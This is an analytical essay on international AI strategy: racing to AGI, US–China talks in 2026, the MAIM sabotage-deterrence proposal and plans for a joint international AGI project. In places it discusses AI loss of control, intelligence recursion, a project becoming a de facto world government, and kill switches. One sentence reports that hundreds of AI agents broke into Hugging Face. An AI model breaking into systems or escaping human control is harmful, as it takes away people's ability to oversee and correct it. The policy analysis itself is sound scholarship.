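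The leading country also needs its lead for two purposes, making AI safe and dominating its rivals, and time used for the first reduces the lead available for the second. If it is eighteen months ahead and needs a twelve-month lead for military superiority, it can slow down by six months to work on safety. Its developers must also recognise when they need to slow down, and the alignment problem must be solvable in the time available.

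Finally, the leader offers terms. In Aschenbrenner's plan, Washington would use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime. This requires that China has not attacked while the lead was growing and that it trusts the United States to keep its side of the bargain. Rendall and his co-authors add that the American government must actually want a safety regime. Otherwise, they think, Aschenbrenner has to assume that the United States could intimidate Beijing, or disarm and overthrow its government, without unacceptable consequences. In one discouraging precedent, the United States failed to turn its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 into an agreement on international control.

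### How far ahead is the United States?

Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, and maybe a year and a half, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent's "many years" refers to chips alone. These statements are compatible, since a country can be years behind in making chips but much closer in model quality.

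None of them is a measurement, however. A president has obvious reasons to say that his country is winning, and McGuire gave no figure. Even someone making a careful estimate would have to choose what to compare. Comparing released models leaves out the systems that companies keep to themselves, and a Chinese model that matches an American one on a public test may do so partly through imitation. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise.

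The plan has twelve to eighteen months to divide between safety and dominance if Trump's figure is right, but almost no time to divide if the true gap in models is only a few months.

### Is China racing?

The case for a national lead also assumes that China is trying to win, or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the countries are not yet in a race to AGI. They observe that governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still move between countries, and that developers publish many leading models for anyone to download. A country that believed world domination was at stake would probably do none of this. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that it is pursuing such a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the story of a Chinese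 race for superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States, some of which have a commercial interest in it.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build AGI, such as Alibaba's planned investment in superintelligence, although a company's plan does not show what the Chinese state intends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can make decisions faster than their adversaries. That is military competition, but it doesn't require AGI. China's effort to make its own chips is harder to interpret, because a country would do this whether it were racing or only trying to escape American export controls.

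Chinese leaders speak mostly about safety and control. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that both presidents had agreed to use their AI dialogue mechanisms well and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). But a government that was racing in secret could make the same statements. The absence of a visible crash programme is better evidence that China isn't racing, though it only covers China's behaviour so far. China might act differently if it came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

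### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At the September summit, the governments set up a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange would take place by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that the White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

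To fill in those details, each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could be one trigger. Hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

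Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the meeting produced little in writing on AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) adds Xi's view that both countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

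American officials described more than this in spoken remarks. Bessent said on television the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would take place.

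Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement concerns the use of AI in war and would not slow AI development. He said it had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The talks show that the two governments can discuss shared dangers while competing, but are not evidence that either would accept a limit on its own progress.

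### Two papers against racing

*Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* share two authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The later paper warns of being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of AI.

At most one country can win a race to advanced AI, and the country that starts the race may not be the winner. If China is not racing now, an American effort to get there first could lead China to start. The United States would then have given up safety for a race it might lose.

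The danger of war comes partly from haste. Rendall and his co-authors expect a race to speed up the automation of military decisions, perhaps including decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Because AI capabilities can't be counted like missiles, each side might also believe that it would win a war. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that a country would deliberately attack to stop a rival's project, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country is an extreme step. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If they are right, the risk of war is greatest when Aschenbrenner's plan is working.

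Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse loss of control using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer has to stop or slow down when the most capable system it has built exceeds the most capable system it could handle safely. Tests for dangerous capabilities are therefore of little use to a country that would continue regardless of the results. Racing also leaves less time for research. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. Alignment would not remove other dangers, such as war or the seizure of power by whoever controls the AI.

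Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff of a mutual race because it is dangerous, then lower the payoff of racing alone because it may not bring dominance.

| Outcome for one country | As advocates of racing see it | After counting the dangers | After doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
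| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the last column, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country that could not influence its rival should therefore still race if it saw any chance that the rival would. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but the problem with their conclusion comes from the order of the numbers.

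### If one side holds back

In reply to these papers, advocates of a national lead argue that if the United States slows down and China does not, the dangers of a race remain and China gets the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that restraint by one country makes restraint by the other more likely. They do not say what a country should do if its rival would race regardless.

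Suppose that China would definitely race against a racing United States. On the paper's numbers, American restraint is then the better choice if it has more than a one in three chance of persuading China to hold back too. If China's decision does not depend on America's at all, restraint is never the better choice. But the paper also mentions that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. A mutual race could then be worth less than 0, in which case holding back would be right even against a rival that races.

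Advocates also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing AI down would slow alignment too. This is plausible for technical work, but less so for laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however good the AI is. A better reply is that the two papers criticize a cruder position than Aschenbrenner's. They define racing as letting speed dominate every other consideration, whereas he wants a lead so that there is room to slow down. But a government would have to keep to that intention while its rival was catching up, and the present American government has not said when it would slow down.

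The size of the lead also matters. A country eighteen months ahead can pause for three months and still be ahead. So the reply is strongest when the lead is small, which is also when the plan has the least time for safety. Chip controls and better security could lengthen the lead without faster development at home, though controls may convince China that it has to race.

### Measuring a lead and knowing when to stop

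To measure the lead, researchers could record how long Chinese developers take to match each new American model on tests that neither side has seen. They would also need estimates of each country's chips and, with the companies' help, of its unreleased models. The plan depends on the differences in all three areas, which a single figure for "the lead" hides.

It is also unclear whether a lead would make a country more secure. Military analysts could ask what a country six, twelve or twenty-four months ahead could do that its rival could not prevent, and how long it would take to build the necessary weapons. If even a two-year lead did not threaten a rival's nuclear forces, the leading country could not expect to dictate terms, and a country would have less to fear from coming second.

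Advocates have said little about when a country should abandon the race. They could name the conditions beforehand, such as a lead too short to complete the necessary safety work, the theft of a leading model, or a rival's offer of a pause that inspectors could check. Without such conditions, a government can always find a reason to continue, either the value of a large lead or the danger of losing a small one. Amodei, who proposed the coalition of democracies in 2024, was calling on developers by 2026 to slow frontier development together.

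## Could rivals hold each other back by threatening sabotage?

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing partly because rivals might attack an AI project before it succeeds. The deterrence school wants to use that danger to restrain governments, which would gain little from starting a project they expected rivals to disable. The school's main text is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

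### Why a state would disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state that sees its rival approaching superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may be able to dominate everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so it has a reason to act before the rival finishes. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

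As with a national lead, much depends on the size of the gap between rivals' systems. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China would probably remain a great power if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. Hendrycks and Khoja single out one activity to deter, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. This could set off an intelligence explosion that turns a small lead into a large one and weakens human control.

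They also think that states can already carry out sabotage. The most advanced AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground. The best chips also come from a fragile chain of manufacturers. A developer could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on better AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unconnected with AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacking state find out whether they are enough.

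Threats work best on governments, which have a lot to lose, so the strategy also includes nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips, stolen models and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third part is competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, and making more chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply. Ordinary AI development would continue under this plan, and only bids for dominance would provoke an attack.

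### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project, and to go further if that fails |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack begins | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What it can see | Incoming missiles, in time to respond | Large data centres, but not easily what the systems inside can do |
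| Whether its response survives a first strike | Almost certainly, because enough weapons would survive | The response comes first, but a rival that finishes early may be able to block it |
| Whether its response works | Almost certainly | Unknown |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the political analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney use differences like these to argue that MAIM is unlikely to work. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, and conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. One missing feature is attribution, which matters because a state that cannot tell who attacked it does not know whom to punish.

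Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges a policy of pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can make a project fail whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur, so the prospect of it can still deter.

That answers the point about attribution, but it makes another difference between MAIM and MAD more troubling. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first at all times. The comparison with Iran is also weak, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

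### Can each side see what the other is building?

MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can disable it. Both sides also need a similar idea of which projects would provoke an attack, and each must believe that the other would attack.

Visibility may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, published *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis gives some reasons in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that represents his own views. For example, developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also become much more capable after its initial training, as people refine it and connect it to other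 software. A foreign government has to judge all this from what its spies can find out.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect, and detection would require the inspections. The state could instead threaten targets that have no clear link to dangerous AI, but that would look like blackmail.

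In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so they may as well agree on some rules. This is a good argument for talks between rivals, but it doesn't show that they would produce a stable balance, because a government that knows the rules can still misjudge what is happening inside a foreign laboratory.

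### Secure against thieves, open to rivals

MIRI's comparison of four scenarios also notes that AI companies need security good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, but if it is too good, rival states can no longer watch the project or interfere with it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and recommend security that would stop terrorists without trying to keep out superpowers. Most other plans for governing AI give companies no reason to limit their security to that level.

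Security that stops criminal gangs but not a superpower's intelligence service is possible in principle, because the intelligence service has far greater resources. But it may be hard to maintain if AI gives ordinary criminals some of the skills of a state. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, added that theft by a rival state might even be stabilising, because it narrows the gap that makes sabotage tempting. But each government that obtains a copy gives criminals another place to steal it from.

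The balance would also change if a country protected its project well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include deterrence among the alternatives to racing, but they warn that rivals of a well-protected project might be able to threaten only missile attacks, which would be unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protective measures that others could see as a drastic escalation.

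Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, recommended almost the opposite in 2026. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making a country's AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so that rivals have less reason to launch one. Under a similar plan that Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its own. They would also invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind, and watch each other closely.

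The underlying disagreement is about how suddenly power could shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers a chance of total dominance. In that case, a well-protected rival is not much of a threat, but if a recursion could produce a decisive advantage within months, the same protection would look like preparation for a takeover. Mazarr admits that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and his plan would be hard to sustain if either government expected a sudden jump.

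### Would the threat be enough?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was the first RAND critique of MAIM. The 2026 proposals share two of its authors, so they are not independent support for it. As Mazarr summarises it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis also thinks sabotage would delay a project more often than stop it, because a developer can return to an earlier version of a model or move to other hardware. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both teams, but even unrestricted cyberattacks and physical strikes never halted development. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

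Rehman and colleagues also question whether a credible threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its own programme loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to escape it.

The threat must also include harm beyond the loss of the AI project. Suppose the benefit of success to a state is nine times as large as this extra harm. Continuing is then worthwhile if the state thinks it has more than a one in ten chance of escaping sabotage. If the benefit and the extra harm were equal, it would need a better than even chance. The threatening state can therefore strengthen deterrence by adding harm, but that means attacking things other than the AI project. Abecassis calls this a move from denial, which makes an action fail, to punishment, which inflicts harm even if the action succeeds. Punishment carries a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

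Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is plausible, but it sets a much lower standard for success. Slowing a determined rival helps a state that needs a little more time, but it doesn't produce a standoff in which every state is deterred from trying.

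The threatening state must also be willing to accept the consequences of carrying out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington suspected this, it could treat their threats as a bluff. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

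### Does believing in superintelligence make war more likely?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND study the danger of war without assuming that a deterrence regime exists. They set out the conditions that make a state more or less likely to start a preventive war and apply them to the development of AGI. They consider such a war much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders believe that advanced AI will radically change the balance of power.

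*Import AI 430* (Clark 2025) describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Keeping officials ignorant of what AI might do seems irresponsible, but convincing them that it will transform the world may make an attack more likely. MAIM has the same problem, because it cannot deter anyone unless leaders on both sides take superintelligence seriously, and a leader who does may decide to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

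So far there is little sign that either superpower thinks this way. In early 2026, Mazarr found that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Abecassis has asked why states have not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. Perhaps they doubt that superintelligence is near, or perhaps they already fear retaliation. If doubt is the reason, deterrence could begin to work once governments recognised the danger, but if they fear retaliation, it would probably remain weak.

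### Where is the red line, and is there time to act?

Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Developers could approach the line gradually, with AI doing a little more of the research each year and no single step large enough to justify an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and his co-authors suggest that this has arguably begun, because they see AI coding agents already playing a crucial role in AI engineering.

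Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can be somewhat vague. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a company could hand its research over to AI without any outsider knowing. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but a line there would prevent advanced AI altogether, so deterrence would differ little from a halt on AI development. Researchers could test possible lines by giving teams of former officials incomplete intelligence about imaginary projects and recording how often they attack too late or attack a harmless project.

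Such exercises could also show how long governments take to respond. Abecassis says that some people expect a recursion to move too fast for a rival to identify it and react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years, but nobody has observed a full recursion. Speed is a particular problem for the escalation ladder, because a government that starts with mild measures has to wait to see whether they work. If each wait takes two months and the whole recursion takes six, the government can try only three measures, so it might skip the mild ones.

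It is also unclear how the standoff would end. MAIM depends on projects large enough to see and attack, and better algorithms or dispersed computing could eventually make such large projects unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off destabilising development for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Wildeford and Delaney add that preserving MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, which the United States may be unwilling to accept while it thinks it could win.

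Hendrycks and colleagues hope that wealth from ordinary AI will ease tensions between the great powers, which could then begin a slow recursion under international supervision and share its benefits. The powers would first have to agree on who runs the project, how much risk to accept and who can order it to stop.

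## Could countries build advanced AI together?

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that deterrence will hold the great powers back until they can develop superintelligence under joint supervision. The joint-project school wants governments to start working together much sooner. If several countries owned the most advanced AI and shared what it earned, none would need to fear that another would build it first. They could also stop to fix a dangerous system without letting a rival get ahead.

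### Four designs

People use the phrase "joint project" for four quite different designs:

- A shared laboratory would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members would pay together for expensive research, such as work on AI safety, but could keep their own AI programmes.
- A monopoly would make advanced development illegal everywhere else. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure facility as the only place where anyone may train models above a set amount of compute. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the facility should distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world.
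- A consortium would sell shares to governments and give them votes in proportion. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.
- An exchange of benefits for restraint, sometimes called "Chips for Peace", would reward countries that agree not to build dangerous systems. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

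The shared laboratory is probably the easiest to set up. The United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union already belong to ITER, a project to develop nuclear fusion. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the EU has 45% of ITER's votes and no other member has more than about 10%. But a shared laboratory does little to stop a race to build advanced AI if its members can keep developing it at home.

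### What one plan would forbid

The philosopher William MacAskill combined a monopoly, a consortium and an exchange of benefits in notes that the research group Forethought published in January 2026. One of them, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, discusses what to prohibit. MacAskill thinks AI research is the most worrying thing an AI system could do, because progress could then become too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja also single out AI research.

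His project would therefore have a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing dangerous technologies such as engineered pathogens. A company could still train a large model to screen for cancer. Governments could require a permit for every large run, or let companies train freely and punish any that produced a forbidden system. Permits are more restrictive, but free training is riskier because a forbidden system would already exist when the authorities found it.

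Few companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could test each model during training or work inside the companies. MacAskill compares a violation to financial fraud, which is illegal although no law lists every form of it. He also wants governments to subsidise AI that would help people cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting or by finding deals that benefit both sides. Rivals could safely have some of these tools too, since both sides gain from such a deal no matter who finds it.

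The boundary may be hard to enforce. MacAskill acknowledges that someone might retrain a permitted model until it had forbidden abilities. The forbidden ability is also close to something companies already sell, since coding agents help to build AI. MacAskill expects companies to make large profits without it, but that depends on whether a model can be very good at ordinary programming and still be bad at AI research.

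### Who would decide, and who would profit

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an organisation that MacAskill calls "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Other economies, including China, could buy shares and join later. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join.

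| Who holds the shares | Share of the whole | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15% between them | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Members only, it seems |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries, but not companies |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values it should follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

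The two-thirds rule constrains the United States less than it seems to, if only voting shares count. Before anyone else bought in, the United States would hold 52 of the founders' 67 shares, or 78% of the votes. It would keep a two-thirds majority until other countries' voting shares exceeded 26% of all shares, and the other founders have only 15%. The protection comes instead from the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, omits that rule.

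Some safeguards are physical. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to a kill switch. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the key, so that nobody could unlock a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. But the project has to unlock a model to use it, so a divided key protects a stored copy much better than a copy running in an American data centre. MacAskill suspects the US government would refuse the kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

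Countries outside the project could still benefit. To be in good standing, a country must not attack members and must show that it has not trained a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without permission. In return, it could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Countries that refused these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. This part of the plan resembles Chips for Peace.

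Countries in good standing would get unequal shares of the tenth of the profits set aside for them, because half is divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with roughly a sixth of the world's people, would get a little under 1% of total profits.

### How sharing could end a race

In most models of an AI race, players take risks because winning is so much better than losing. A joint project narrows that gap by giving every member a share of the prize. Members also pool their money, researchers and chips, which could put them far enough ahead of outsiders to slow down at dangerous moments. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. To secure that lead, he would fund training runs three or even ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. AGI would then arrive sooner,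 which he accepts in exchange for more control over its development.

This works only if the countries that could race either join the project or have a good reason not to race. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he presumes that the United States would not agree to include it. Without China, Intelsat for AGI resembles the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in 2024, but with more formal rights for America's partners. Like a country racing alone, its members would shorten their lead over China with every month they spent on safety.

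A profit share also does little to address the fear of domination. Dividends will not much reassure a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to disarm it, and neither will a promise to respect its sovereignty, because that promise comes from the countries it fears. The government would need safeguards it could check or control itself.

Members could break the arrangement too. The United States might seize the data centres on its territory as soon as they produced AGI, or another member might take a copy of the model and leave. The race would then resume among countries that had all learned from the same research.

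If everyone keeps the agreement, the project itself may become too powerful. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) warns that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a worldwide project might become more powerful than any country that joined it. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies partly because of this risk. Each member would fear being pushed aside by the others and would demand checks on their power, and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. Those checks would protect members from one another but do much less for people in countries without a vote.

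### The satellite precedent

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues from the history of Intelsat that a leading country may choose to share a valuable technology. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. It chose an international one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because the telephone company AT&T would otherwise have built a system that served mainly rich countries. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, before any talks with other governments. The interim agreements were ready two years later, and Intelsat covered every continent by 1969.

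The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win some European support. The requirement for some of these decisions dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In 1973 permanent agreements capped the American share at 40%.

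Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a large technical lead will give its partners a real say when it needs their goodwill. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could decide wars. Armed forces built their own satellite systems. The Soviet Union had little use for an international network because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic, so nobody had to persuade a rival superpower to give anything up.

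### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States asked the Soviet Union to give up national control of nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the attempt for lessons about AI. It began with the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which a group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. They believed that inspections alone could not prevent an arms race, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own all the raw materials for nuclear fuel and carry out every dangerous activity itself.

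Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no one country would have them all if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only after several earlier stages.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He removed the Security Council's veto over atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its choice was "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed keeping the veto and reversing the order, so that countries would first destroy all atomic weapons,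 within three months. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined" because it faced so many obstacles that removing one would probably not have saved it. One obstacle was the order of the stages. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The United States could have withdrawn after the survey with valuable intelligence and all its bombs.

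Inspection was another obstacle, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet facilities to a preventive attack. Stalin was also committed to building a bomb, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Many American officials had little interest in a deal because they expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the failure on countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because both governments also worried more specifically about how exposed they would be while the other side still had something to hand over.

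### What carries over to AI

MacAskill's plan has a similar imbalance. A country in good standing must stop its largest training runs and let others verify this, while the project trains still larger models. In 1946 *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process, and Chinese officials could ask a similar question about AI. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that international control might have succeeded if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior position. China would have to accept such a position in MacAskill's project, where the United States would hold most of the votes. Parity between the superpowers might also have helped, which suggests an agreement on AI could be easier while the American lead is small.

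The experts of 1946 also believed that denatured nuclear fuel would be very hard to turn into a bomb, but no such fuel is possible. A ban limited to dangerous AI models similarly needs a technical boundary between models that people can turn into dangerous ones and models that they cannot. Researchers can at least test that boundary before a treaty depends on it, by trying to retrain permitted models for forbidden work.

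In several ways, AI looks harder to control than nuclear technology did. Private companies lead its development, it is already worth a great deal to the economy, and it costs less to enter the field. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack gains little from having more, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. AI also hasn't destroyed a city, as the bomb had before talks on the Baruch Plan began. On the other hand, they think today's great powers have less directly opposed interests than those of 1946 and know more about each other. They also caution that the Baruch Plan is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

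The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. After the plan to centralize nuclear weapons failed, countries set up a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, in 1957. This favours MacAskill's narrow monopoly over MAGIC's broad one, though a narrow monopoly depends more on drawing the boundary correctly.

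### Slow, leaky and fragile?

Critics expect an international project to be slow. To avoid this, MacAskill would let the United States run it day to day and give other countries a say only on major decisions. But under his draft treaty, releasing a model is a major decision. If every release needed two-thirds of the votes, the project could fall behind outsiders that needed nobody's permission. Approving routine releases in advance would help.

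Involving more countries also gives spies more places to look. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who joined the Manhattan Project from Britain, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. MacAskill would limit full access to a few founding countries, several of which are used to sharing secrets with each other. A single project would have fewer sites to protect than several competing companies, but it would also be a much more valuable target, because a thief who got in would have the best AI in the world.

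The same concentration makes mistakes more serious. If the only developer misjudged the safety of its system, no competitor with different methods could notice the error or offer something safer. But a project without close rivals would have more time to find its own mistakes, and it could hire several companies to work on the problem separately. MAGIC's single facility would make such independent checking harder.

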